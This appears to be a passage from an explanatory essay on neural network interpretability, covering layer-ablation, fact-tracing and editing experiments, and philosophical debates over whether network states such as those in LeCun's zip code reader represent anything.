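Removing one component at a time understates the effect of components that back each other up, but overstates the effect of components that only work together. For example, suppose the network outputs the smaller of two components' estimates, and its normal output is 9. Removing either component reduces the output to 0, so the two separate losses add up to 18, twice the normal output.

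One remedy from game theory is to average each component's effect over the possible orders of removal. In the first network, removing *A* and then *B* lowers performance by 1 and then 9, while removing *B* and then *A* lowers it by 0 and then 10. On average, *A* accounts for 5.5 and *B* for 4.5, which add up to the total of 10. But these averages hide the most useful fact, which is that either component alone can do nearly all the work of both. The table's four rows show more about how the network is organised. Such tables are impractical for large networks, since 80 layers already form 3,160 pairs, without counting groups of three.

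### Deleting and resetting layers in image classifiers

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) compared two kinds of image classifier. The first was a 15-layer version of VGG, a design without residual connections. It was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Deleting any one layer reduced its accuracy to chance.

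The second was a residual network of 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks. Deleting a single block made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image, where accuracy fell modestly. A 200-layer network trained on the larger ImageNet collection gave similar results. When Veit and colleagues deleted or shuffled more blocks at once, the error rose smoothly.

The formulas for two layers help to explain the contrast. A network without residual connections calculates *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*)). Deleting the first layer leaves *f*₂(*x*), and the second layer gets a kind of input it has never had before. With residual connections, the output is

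*x* + *f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*x* + *f*₁(*x*)).

Deleting the first block leaves *x* + *f*₂(*x*), so the second block still gets part of its usual input. Each block gives the signal a choice between going through and going round, so a network with *n* blocks has 2ⁿ routes from input to output. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ routes, and the error was still only about 20%. (The paper says this is about a millionth of the original number, but it is about a thousandth.)

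Veit and colleagues compare the routes to a committee whose members vote. The comparison fits the smooth rise in error, but the routes share blocks, and each block works on the sum of what reaches it, so removing one route affects others. These deletions also don't show what role any layer plays. Every layer was indispensable in the VGG network, where the layers form a single chain, but almost no single layer was in the residual network. Both results reflect how the layers are connected more than what they do.

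Resetting a layer to its initial weights can reveal differences between layers that deletion does not. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) called a layer "critical" if resetting it ruined the network's performance and "ambient" if resetting it had almost no effect. In VGG networks, the layers near the input were critical, and those near the output were largely ambient. A network can therefore depend on a layer that hardly needed training.

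An experiment suggests why, using a small handwritten-digit classifier with three hidden layers of 256 units each. Resetting any layer after the first to its own initial weights did little harm, but giving any layer fresh random weights reduced accuracy to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the later layers of such networks act as random transformations of the first layer's output. That would explain both results, because the rest of the network would have adapted to one particular set of random weights. The distance a layer's weights moved during training did not clearly predict whether that layer was critical.

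They then tested residual networks, excluding the first block of each stage, which tended to be critical. The table gives the percentage of images that the networks misclassified. In the last two columns, the networks were trained with the change applied to all of the tested blocks at once.

| Network and images | Intact | One block reset (average) | Blocks frozen at random weights | Blocks left out |
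|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

The blocks were almost unnecessary for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet, which is harder, the deeper network did much better with untrained blocks than with none. Whether a layer matters therefore depends on the task as well as the network.

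The experiments also produced a real case of the *A*-and-*B* problem. The network performed poorly when Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually ambient layers together, but they could reset about half of the layers together if they chose them carefully, for example by taking every other layer. "Ambient" therefore describes a layer's importance while the other layers are intact.

### Skipping and reordering layers in language models

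Nora Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment on transformers in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Only the first layer was crucial; deleting any other layer barely increased perplexity, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the text that actually follows.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, which they tested on a million tokens of ordinary text. The models generally kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. Changes to the first layer were again the main exception, and swapping the last two layers was another in the Pythia models. For the layers in between, swapping two did less harm than deleting one. The researchers take this as evidence that some of the layers'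 operations give much the same result in either order, though they say this needs further experiments. They also warn that averaging over so many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed many layers at once, mainly in the 32-layer model Llama2-7B. They compare the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line, each adding a few strokes or none. The experiments started with the layers at the centre and took in more and more of the stack. Across a range of benchmarks, the changes ranked as follows, from most to least harmful:

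1. replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer
2. skipping them
3. running them all on the same input and averaging the results
4. running them in reverse order
5. running them in random order
6. running them in parallel, as in the third change, but feeding the average back in several times.

Running the middle layers in the wrong order did less harm than leaving them out, so they must contribute something useful even when their input comes from a layer they don't normally follow.

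The experiment with copied layers is weak evidence that the middle layers perform different functions, though they may well do so. Sun and colleagues draw that conclusion because one layer could not replace the others. But skipping the middle layers also removes all those functions, and it did less harm, so the extra damage must come from the repetition. Their follow-up suggests that this happens because repeating the centre layer pushes the hidden states away from the range that later layers normally receive.

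The changes lowered scores most on mathematics and reasoning, while scores on tasks that depend more on common sense fell less. In one example, the model had to find the total cost of three sets of clothes. With some layers running in parallel, it still set up the right sums but wrote that 42 × 3 is 142. The order of the layers apparently mattered less for choosing a calculation than for carrying it out, though this is only one example.

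These experiments measure damage at the output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, also measured how skipping one layer changes the work of the layers after it, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B. Let Δ be what a later layer normally adds to the running total, and Δ′ what it adds when the model has skipped an earlier layer. Their measure is the length of the difference divided by the length of the original contribution:

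‖Δ − Δ′‖ / ‖Δ‖

For example, if a layer normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, and now adds (3, 1), the difference has length 3 and the score is 0.6.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected the layers after it. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers but changed the model's output about as much. The late layers therefore seem to make important contributions that depend little on one another.

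Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effects at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect at those positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The causal role of the first half is to produce information that later positions use, while the second half mostly adjusts the prediction at the current position.

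They also asked whether harder problems use more layers. If a network solves a problem in steps within a single pass, the later steps must happen in later layers because they need the results of the earlier ones. But the depth at which layers mattered did not increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required. In another test, on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the state at one position with an average state, a form of mean ablation. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the model, and the tokens for later steps did not stay important longer than the others.

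They found no sign that the models combine intermediate results in this way, but this doesn't show that the models never do, particularly because many of the measurements used only ten problems.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found a larger role for the middle layers. They used the same measure on several models solving mathematics problems, and removing middle layers disturbed later computation the most. They also ranked attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention part, by how strongly each seemed to combine information with other heads. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the highest-ranked heads reduced accuracy the most and removing the lowest-ranked heads reduced it the least, with random heads in between. The random removals control for the number of heads lost.

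The middle layers can be both the easiest to delete and the most influential because the studies measured different things. Deleting a layer can change what many later layers add and still leave the most likely next word the same, especially in ordinary text. The steep fall in mathematics scores that Sun and colleagues found also suggests that easy predictions are a poor test of what the middle layers do. The exact location of the most influential layers is still unsettled, since Csordás and colleagues found strong effects across most of the first half of a much larger model.

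### A contrast with models for tables

Transformers can also make predictions from tables. Such a model receives rows with known answers, such as records of past customers who did or didn't repay a loan, and predicts the answers for new rows. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in six of these models across 49 classification tasks.

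As in language models, skipping an early layer generally did the most harm, and skipping a middle or late one did little. But swapping layers harmed the tabular models considerably more than it harms language models. Balef and colleagues suggest that neighbouring layers may have adapted closely to each other, or that a swap may be harder to recover from because it disturbs two layers at once. The second reason alone can't explain the difference, because a swap also disturbs two layers in a language model.

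The comparison is also rough because it sets new results for tabular models against other researchers' results for language models, which used different measures of performance. Several of the tabular models have only 12 layers, so each swap affects a larger share of the network than it would in Llama2-7B. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that residual connections always make layer order unimportant.

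Removing early layers reduced performance less in TabICL and LimiX-2M than in the other four models. Both do more processing before the data reach the first of these layers, which suggests that the first layers matter so much in the other models because they put the input into a form that later layers can use. A layer's causal role depends on what the network does before and after it, so layers with the same number in two models may have different roles.

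### What the stage names add

Several groups have gone on to name stages of processing. Lad and colleagues propose four for language models:

1. Detokenization joins fragments of text into words and names.
2. Feature engineering builds up information about the context.
3. Prediction ensembling turns this information into candidates for the next token, with many units "voting" on them.
4. Residual sharpening removes leftover information and settles the final probabilities.

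Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped layers, and found that the first layer is indispensable, the last sometimes is, and any one of the others can usually be removed with little harm. These results barely distinguish the second stage from the third, since deleting a layer from either does little harm, so the boundary between them comes from other measurements. When the researchers converted the hidden state after each layer directly into a prediction, they found little progress towards the final answer before about halfway through the model. They also counted units that raise the probability of particular tokens, and found that these units begin to appear at around the same depth.

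The deletion results alone don't justify the name "detokenization" either. The model fails without its first layer, but it would also fail if that layer only put the input into a usable form, and Lad and colleagues themselves describe the layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into numbers. Attention patterns provide better evidence for the name. Early heads attend more to nearby tokens, and one head in the second layer of a Pythia model moves information from the earlier fragments of a word to its last fragment. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis and caution that the stages overlap and that individual tokens may follow a different course.

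Csordás and colleagues found that layers stop affecting later positions about halfway through the network. This gives some independent support to the halfway boundary and to the claim that the second half mostly works on the current prediction, but it doesn't show that the units there work by voting.

Balef and colleagues had to rename three of the four stages for tabular models, and they could see the third stage clearly in only two of the six models.

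In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) divide language models into layers for "conceptualization", "reasoning" and "textualization". They compared hidden states for the same question in different languages. The states became more alike in the early layers, stayed alike through the middle ones and diverged near the output. This is good evidence that the middle states depend less on the language of the question. It doesn't show that the middle layers reason, because their states would also be alike if those layers only kept a record of the question's meaning.

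Shao and colleagues also call some of the later reasoning layers "idle", because the states before and after them have a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. But showing that a layer is idle takes an ablation, because a layer can add a vector a third as long as the existing state, at right angles to it, and still leave a similarity of about 0.95. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers make relatively small changes but still matter for the output.

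### Damage and the normal role of a part

Psychologists who study brain damage have long worried about inferring what a part does from what goes wrong without it. Their strongest evidence for separate parts is the double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability X but keeps Y, while another loses Y but keeps X. The first patient alone might have lost X because it is harder than Y, but the second patient rules that explanation out.

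David Plaut showed in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) that even this pattern doesn't require a separate part for each ability. He studied a network that reads words through their meanings. A direct route turned the letters into a rough meaning, and "clean-up" units then pulled it towards the nearest correct meaning. Damage to the direct route impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up units had the opposite effect.

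Both routes handled every word, although a researcher who had only these results might conclude that the network had one module for abstract words and another for concrete words. Concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, so they gained more from clean-up. This made them more robust to damage to the direct route but more vulnerable when the clean-up units failed. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects, which makes single cases risky to interpret.

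The double dissociation correctly showed that the two routes contribute differently, but naming each route after the words most affected would be a mistake. Researchers can make the same mistake with a language model if they remove a component, find that answers about chemistry get worse, and call it the chemistry component.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried methods from neuroscience on a device that people already understand. They simulated the 6502, a chip from early home computers, as it ran three video games. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, because the games need different operations. But these transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use, so it would be a mistake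 to conclude from the results that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

An investigator would learn much more by disabling the chip's whole adder and testing individual instructions than by using the parts and behaviours Jonas and Kording chose, but would first have to know that the chip contains an adder. Ablation is much more informative when it tests a specific hypothesis about a component than when it only lists the tasks it impairs.

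Later components sometimes compensate for the removal of an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that the removed component did little in the intact network.

### Locating and editing facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues used restoration to investigate where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model, recalls a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They ran the model on the start of a sentence stating the fact and recorded its internal states. Next they added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. Finally, they restored one state at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

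Over 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues also restored the feed-forward and attention contributions separately, over runs of neighbouring layers. At the same token, the feed-forward parts recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention parts only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers play the main role in recalling facts about a subject.

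To test this, they changed a fact by altering one weight matrix in one of those layers. They treated the matrix *W* as a memory that turns a "key" *k*, standing for the subject, into a "value" *v*, which carries the facts. A simplified version of their edit is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

The new matrix maps *k* exactly to *v* and leaves the result unchanged for any key at right angles to *k*. The full method adjusts the formula to protect the keys that the model commonly uses. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model also gave answers consistent with Rome to reworded prompts. Meng and colleagues took the success of such edits as support for their account of where the model stored facts.

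In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship in GPT-J between how large an effect tracing showed at a layer for a given fact and how well editing that layer worked. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effect. The choice of layer predicted editing success far better than the tracing result for that layer. They also tried several other versions of the editing task, and even in one designed to resemble tracing closely, the tracing results improved the predictions only slightly.

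The seesaw network shows how this can happen. To make it report balance for loads of 1, 3, 2 and 2, we could change the weights that feed *L* or cut the connection from *Q* to the output. The second edit works for those loads, but it doesn't show that the connection from *Q* calculates turning forces. An edit only has to override a result somewhere on its way to the output. In a transformer, residual connections carry each contribution forward, so there are many such places.

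The finding by Hase and colleagues undermines the use of successful edits as evidence of where a model stores a fact. It doesn't refute the tracing results, since restoring a middle-layer state does bring back much of the answer. Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch reached a similar conclusion for a different behaviour, truthfulness, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). When they optimised their edits, editing randomly chosen locations could work about as well as editing the locations an earlier method had picked out.

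Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that the apparent location found by tracing can change with the details of the experiment. Adding noise to a subject's name can identify different components than replacing it with another real name. Restoring several neighbouring layers together can also produce a larger peak than one would expect from the layers' separate effects.

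Later work gives a reason to keep using location. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues tried to make models forget facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They compared components chosen for their effect on the output with components that an analysis of recall had shown to retrieve the fact. Changing the second group removed the facts more robustly. The models were less likely to output them when the format of the question changed, and the facts were harder to teach back. Location helped here only when the researchers had worked out what the components contributed to recall and tested more than whether the model gave a new answer to the original question.

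## Whether success can be explained without saying what the parts represent

Guo and colleagues called one component a retriever of facts, which describes it by what its states are about. Most earlier ablation experiments needed no such description, so perhaps we can explain a network's success without saying what its parts represent. Clark's example, a network that reads handwritten zip codes, is small enough to test this on.

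### The zip code network

LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, used digits from letters handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York. Contractors for the Postal Service found the zip codes and cut them into single digits. A program then fitted each digit into a 16 × 16 pixel grid, with values from −1 for blank paper to 1 for ink. The researchers trained the network on 7,291 digits and tested it on another 2,007.

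The first hidden layer consists of twelve feature maps. A feature map is a grid of units with the same weights, so every unit does the same calculation on a different patch of the image. Each patch is 5 × 5 pixels, and the patches of neighbouring units are offset by two pixels, so each map has 8 × 8 units. The second hidden layer is arranged the same way but takes its input from the first layer's maps instead of the image. Each of its units receives patches from eight of the twelve maps, all at the same place. Units in the last two layers don't have to share weights or take their input from small patches.

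| Layer | Units | Inputs to each unit | Connections | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 768 (12 maps of 8 × 8) | 25 pixels | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| Second hidden | 192 (12 maps of 4 × 4) | 200 units in 8 maps | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| Third hidden | 30 | all 192 units | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output | 10, one for each digit | all 30 units | 310 | 310 |

Free parameters are the numbers that training can set independently. The network has 9,760 of them for 64,660 connections, counting one adjustable constant (a "bias") for each unit.

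After 23 passes through the training digits, the network misclassified 10 of them (0.14%) and 102 of the test digits (5.0%). LeCun and colleagues also let it reject digits when its two highest outputs were too close in value. It had to reject 12.1% of the test digits to bring the error rate on the rest down to 1%. For comparison, they trained a network with a single hidden layer of 40 units, each receiving the whole image. It misclassified 1.6% of the training digits and 8.1% of the test digits, and had to reject 19.4% of the test digits to reach the same 1% error rate.

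### What the design explains

Several features of the design help to explain this success, and none of them requires us to say what any state represents:

- Local connections mean that a unit in the first layer needs 25 weights for the image instead of 256.
- Shared weights reduce the free parameters of the first layer from 19,968 to 1,068, and those of the second from 38,592 to 2,592.
- The spacing between patches discards some information about exact positions, which matter little for telling one digit from another.

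LeCun and colleagues explain the network's success mainly by its number of free parameters. A network with fewer free parameters is less able to fit accidental features of the training digits, so it should do better on new digits if it is still powerful enough for the task.

That can't be the whole explanation. The plain network had 10,690 free parameters, only about a tenth more. It also made over ten times as many mistakes on the digits it had trained on, so overfitting was not its only problem. It had one hidden layer instead of three, which further complicates the comparison. LeCun and colleagues also got worse results when they tried networks with fewer feature maps.

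The constraints must also suit handwriting. Suppose someone rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random way. The plain network would learn as well as before, because its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. The zip code network would lose its advantage, because a 5 × 5 patch would contain pixels from all over the digit. Its design helps because nearby pixels are related in real images and because the same kind of stroke can appear in different places.

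This explanation uses facts about the domain, namely ink and handwriting, but it relates them to the network's layout without attributing content to any of the network's internal states.

### What a feature map marks

One can't tell from the design what the twelve maps have learned to do. LeCun and colleagues report that some of the trained sets of weights can be interpreted as feature detectors, for example ones that estimate how brightness changes across a patch.

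Suppose a map has weights of 4 for the middle column of the patch and −1 for the other four columns. A vertical line through the middle of an otherwise blank patch gives a total of 40. A horizontal line through the middle, blank paper and solid ink each give 0. We can describe the causal role of the map's units by listing these weights and the later units they affect. Their representational role is to mark where vertical strokes occur.

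The second description explains why weights of 4 and −1 are useful, since the digit 4 usually contains a vertical stroke and the digit 2 doesn't. It also helps explain the next layer, where a unit that receives patches from this map and from a map for horizontal strokes can respond to the corner of a 7.

Saying what the parts represent also helps to locate mistakes. LeCun and colleagues attributed most of the network's errors to digits that had been cut out wrongly. Suppose a vertical stroke from the next digit is left in the image and the network gives the wrong answer. The map has correctly marked a stroke, but the later layers have combined it with a digit it doesn't belong to. If a crease in the envelope had produced the same pixels, the map would have marked a stroke where there was none. The activations would be identical in both cases, so no list of causes inside the network could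 distinguish them.

### The argument from success to content

Shea has developed the fullest case for taking such descriptions literally. The core of the argument, in a form that fits the zip code network, has four steps:

1. The network correctly reads about 95% of digits that it has never received before, and this needs explaining.
2. A causal account of a single reading explains why the network gave that output. It leaves out whether the output was right, which depends on what somebody wrote.
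3. To explain why the outputs are generally right, we must relate the network's internal states to the digits on the envelopes.
4. Internal states represent the domain if they have such a relation to it and the network's success depends on that relation.

The argument needs an account of which states carry the content. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, insists on making this explicit, and Shea's thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), proposes that clusters of activations carry it. The activations of the third hidden layer are 30 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a 30-dimensional space. If 3s written by many different people produce points close together in that space, the whole cluster carries the content, rather than any single unit. A new 3 that falls in the same cluster has the same effects as the old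 ones, and the network classifies it correctly because the cluster stands for 3s.

Shea's later book, *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), gives a more general way to decide what a state represents. A state correlates with many things. Activity in the vertical map, for example, correlates with vertical strokes, with the digits 1 and 4, and perhaps with the habits of people who write upright. The state's content comes from whichever relation best explains how the system achieves the results that training or evolution has reinforced.

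The first two steps are hard to dispute. A carelessly written 4 and a carelessly written 9 could produce the same pixels, and the same chain of causes would then lead to the same answer, which would be right for one and wrong for the other.

The third step is too strong as it stands. We can explain why errors should be rare without looking inside the network. Training found weights that give few errors on 7,291 digits, the design limits how far the network can memorise them, and the test digits come from the same mail as the training digits. The network's success also doesn't guarantee that it has states that represent strokes. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman report that a much simpler method gets only 5.5% of the same test digits wrong. It stores the training images, finds the one closest to each new image pixel by pixel,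 and copies its label.

In *The explanatory need for mental representations in cognitive science* (2003), the philosopher Barbara Von Eckardt distinguishes what a possible explanation of a capacity needs from what the true explanation needs. On this view, a possible explanation does not need internal representations, but the true one quite likely does. The twin seesaw network illustrates this gap, since it gives all the same answers as the original without calculating two turning forces. If we ask how this particular network reads digits, the third step holds, and the answer has to specify which aspects of the handwriting its intermediate states track.

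A different objection to the fourth step is that we can explain the network's successes equally well without saying that the map represents vertical strokes. We could say instead that the map's activity correlates with vertical strokes, and that the later layers give right answers because of that correlation.

Failures are harder to paraphrase in terms of correlation, because a correlation can be weak but not false. *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (Bechtel, 1998) draws on Ruth Millikan's argument about an instrument for detecting radiation leaks. If there is never a leak, all its alarms are false and have never correlated with leaks, but they still represent leaks because detecting leaks is the instrument's purpose. For the crease in the envelope, we would similarly have to add that the later layers give right answers only when the map's activity comes from a real stroke, and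 that this time it didn't. The paraphrase would then include a relation to the domain, later processing that relies on it, and a standard for error, which together are most of what Shea means by representation.

Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the trained weights. This case is awkward for any view that makes content depend on history, as Shea's does in part. The resulting network would read zip codes just as well, though its states never developed in response to digits. If they lack content for that reason, content can't be necessary to explain how the network reads correctly now. Shea replies that the answer depends on why we attribute content. He considers three possible reasons in the thesis, and argues that two support a role for history and the third is compatible with one. History does explain why the trained network has weights that work, whereas the randomly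 generated network has them by chance.

### Ramsey's objection

William Ramsey, a philosopher of cognitive science, thinks that most of the states called representations in neural networks aren't really representations. In a 1997 paper, he argued that explanations of networks would lose nothing if we stopped treating hidden units and weights as representations. Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) extends the argument to much of neuroscience. It compares representations to the solid spheres that were supposed to carry the stars. The spheres helped explain the stars' motion while astronomers believed that the sky turned. Once Copernicus proposed that the earth turned instead, the spheres were no longer needed, but he and others kept them.

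In Ramsey's view, a state counts as a representation only if it does a representation's job. *Metaphor and Truth*, Tonneau's (2011) review of the book, quotes a comparison with biology. If a biologist calls a structure a pump and it turns out only to absorb a chemical, then it is more like a sponge. Calling it a pump would be false, not just unhelpful.

Ramsey finds two notions of representation in work on networks and the brain, and rejects both:

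- On the receptor notion, a state represents whatever it reliably responds to, perhaps with the added condition that responding to it is the state's function. But a gun's firing pin reliably responds to the trigger, and its designer put it there for that purpose, and it represents nothing.
- On the tacit notion, a system's weights or dispositions represent what it "knows". But then a vase represents the fact that it breaks when someone hits it.

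Ramsey adds that if we count every internal state that responds to a particular input as a representation, we can hardly conceive of a mechanism without one. But the claim that minds use representations should be an interesting one that might turn out false.

On this view, a unit in the vertical map is a relay. Ink on the paper affects the unit, the unit affects later units, and saying that the unit represents a stroke adds nothing to this causal explanation. This is a good objection to the claim that detecting something is enough to represent it. It is weaker against the argument from success, which also requires that the unit's relation to strokes explain why the network's answers are right.

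Ramsey allows two other notions of representation, both of which he associates with classical programs. One starts from tasks whose inputs and outputs are symbols, such as multiplying 23 by 57. An explanation that divides the task into additions needs inputs and outputs for each addition, and those stand for numbers too. Tonneau points out that Ramsey later expresses some doubt about this notion. The other notion is an internal model, such as a map that a rat uses to find its way through a maze.

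The first of these matters for componential explanation because, if a network divides its task into sub-tasks, the states that pass between them should qualify as representations by the same reasoning. In the original seesaw network, *L* and *R* are the results of one sub-task and the starting point for the next, like the partial sums in a multiplication. So Ramsey's conclusion about networks depends partly on whether they have separable stages, which varies from one network to another.

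Others have drawn Ramsey's boundary more narrowly or more broadly. Tonneau argues that the same reasoning counts against every kind of internal representation. A map on paper represents a town because somebody uses it as a map, and there is nobody inside the head to use an internal one. *Representation Re-construed* defends the receptor notion, but only for systems we construe as organisms. That condition rules out the firing pin, but presumably also the zip code network.

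Bechtel argues that even James Watt's governor for steam engines contains a representation, though it looks like an even less promising case. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that turns with the engine's flywheel. When the wheel speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the wheel slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of control without representations, partly because standard explanations of it never mention them. Bechtel replies that the arms, the valve and the flywheel work on different physical principles, and that we understand why the governor works only when we see that the angle of the arms stands in for the speed of the wheel.

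Bechtel is right that the explanation depends on the match between the arms' angle and the engine's speed. If the spindle slipped, the arms would drop while the engine raced, and the valve would open when it should close. But Ramsey could accept all of this and still call the arms a relay. The two would agree on how the governor works, how it fails and how to repair it, so an engineer doesn't need their disagreement resolved.

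### Egan's gloss and computation without content

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Frances Egan (2014) rejects the choice between real representations and none by distinguishing mathematical content from cognitive content. In a theory of vision, for example, part of the visual system may compute a certain function of a grid of light intensities. Its states then stand for the function's numerical inputs and outputs. This mathematical content would stay the same if the mechanism processed something other than light. The states' cognitive content, such as edges in the scene, belongs to what Egan calls a gloss, which shows how the calculation contributes to a task that interests us. Our purposes partly determine which gloss we use.

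The seesaw network fits this view well. It computes |2*a* + *b* − *c* − 2*d*| whether the numbers are loads on pegs or scores in a basketball game. The function is a property of the network, and "turning force" and "home team's score" are two interpretations of it.

Success is still a matter of fact if content is a gloss, because Egan also appeals to facts about the network's surroundings. For the zip code network, these would include the fact that people write digits with strokes. Egan and Shea could therefore agree on the weights, the function, the handwriting and the error rate. They disagree about whether "this map marks vertical strokes" states a further fact about the network or is a useful way to present the other facts.

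For a trained network, the evidence supports each view on a different point. The network was trained to name digits, which rules out many glosses. Even if activity in the map also tracked the age of the writer, this would not explain why the network's answers are right. But the training does not decide between "vertical stroke", "dark vertical band" and "sharp change in brightness from left to right", since all three would explain the successes on ordinary envelopes. At that level of detail, it seems fair to choose according to our purposes. Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) develops this deflationary view at greater length.

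Gualtiero Piccinini goes further in *Computation without Representation* (2008), arguing that we can say what a system computes without knowing what, if anything, it represents. On his account, a system computes if it has the function of processing its states according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they stand for. He doesn't deny that some computing systems also have representations.

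Oron Shagrir argued in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001) that content is sometimes needed for this. In a simplified version of his example, a device has two inputs and three signal levels. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count low and medium as 0 and high as 1, the device outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which makes it an AND gate. If we count only low as 0, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, which makes it an OR gate. We can't tell from the wiring which gate it is. Shagrir holds that this depends on what the signals represent, while Piccinini holds that it depends on which differences the rest of the machine responds to.

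Piccinini's answer works for the zip code network, because the later weights determine how much each difference in activation matters. We can say what the network computes without knowing that its inputs will be digits. But this explains only that the network computes a certain function. We still have to refer to the handwriting to explain why that function is good for sorting mail.

### Structural resemblance

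Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie think that networks can represent in a more demanding sense than a detector does. In *How do Connectionist Networks Compute*, they reject the conventional account of computation in networks and replace it with one based on how connection weights represent. In *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content* (1998), O'Brien had already linked networks to analog devices, which work because their physical quantities vary in the same pattern as the things they model.

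The resemblance is structural. The distances between the dots on a road map have the same pattern as the distances between the towns, though no dot looks like a town. Similarly, the relations among a network's states or weights may have the same pattern as the relations among things in the domain. Even *L* in the seesaw network has a simple structure of this kind, because a larger turning force always produces a larger activation, and the subtraction in the next layer relies on that.

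A feature map has a richer structure. Neighbouring units correspond to neighbouring places on the sheet of paper, and each unit in the next layer receives input from a small neighbourhood of the map, so it can respond to a horizontal stroke above a vertical one, as in a 7, but not to the same strokes with their positions reversed. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, the companion paper by LeCun's group, describes a later network in which shifting the image shifts the pattern on a feature map without otherwise changing it. The feature map looks very much like the internal models that Ramsey accepts, since it shares a structure with the sheet and later processing uses that structure.

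However, the map would have the same layout in an untrained network with random weights. The resemblance explains the "here" in "a vertical stroke occurs here", but explaining "vertical stroke" requires the trained weights.

Resemblance is also very common. A rat's internal map might have the same structure as several other mazes, or as a wiring diagram. The maze also resembles the map as much as the map resembles the maze, but the maze doesn't represent the map. Ramsey answers that the map represents this maze because the rat is using it to get through this maze. That seems right, but it means that use determines what the map represents, and someone who thinks detectors represent things can appeal to use as well. Structure adds a reason to think that a state does more than pass on a signal. Someone with a map of three towns can read off which two are closest together, although nobody recorded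 that fact when drawing it, while a firing pin has no structure that could be used in a similar way.

### Problems that call for representation

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio approached the matter from the side of the task in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). They agreed that the governor needs no representations, but thought it a poor guide to thinking. The speed of the flywheel is always there to push on the arms. Other tasks are "representation-hungry", and Clark and Toribio describe two kinds:

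- Some tasks involve things that are absent, that don't exist or that might have happened, such as planning next year's holiday.
- Others require the same response to things that have little in common physically, or different responses to things that look alike.

Reading digits belongs to the second kind. A vertical line one pixel wide and the same line moved two columns to the right are both 1s, but they have no inked pixels in common. A narrow 7 can share most of its inked pixels with a 1. Between the image and the answer, the network therefore has to group some images that differ and separate some that are alike, and Clark and Toribio think this sort of regrouping calls for representation.

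A representation-hungry task gives us a reason to look for representations, but it doesn't show where they are or whether there are any between the input and the output. The ten output units already group the images by digit. Copying the label of the closest stored image also works fairly well on the same task, and that method needs a large store of images but has no stage that finds strokes.

The zip code network is never given a task of the first kind, because the digit is always in its input. A language model is given such a task when someone asks it how tall the Eiffel Tower is, because the tower itself is not in the input.

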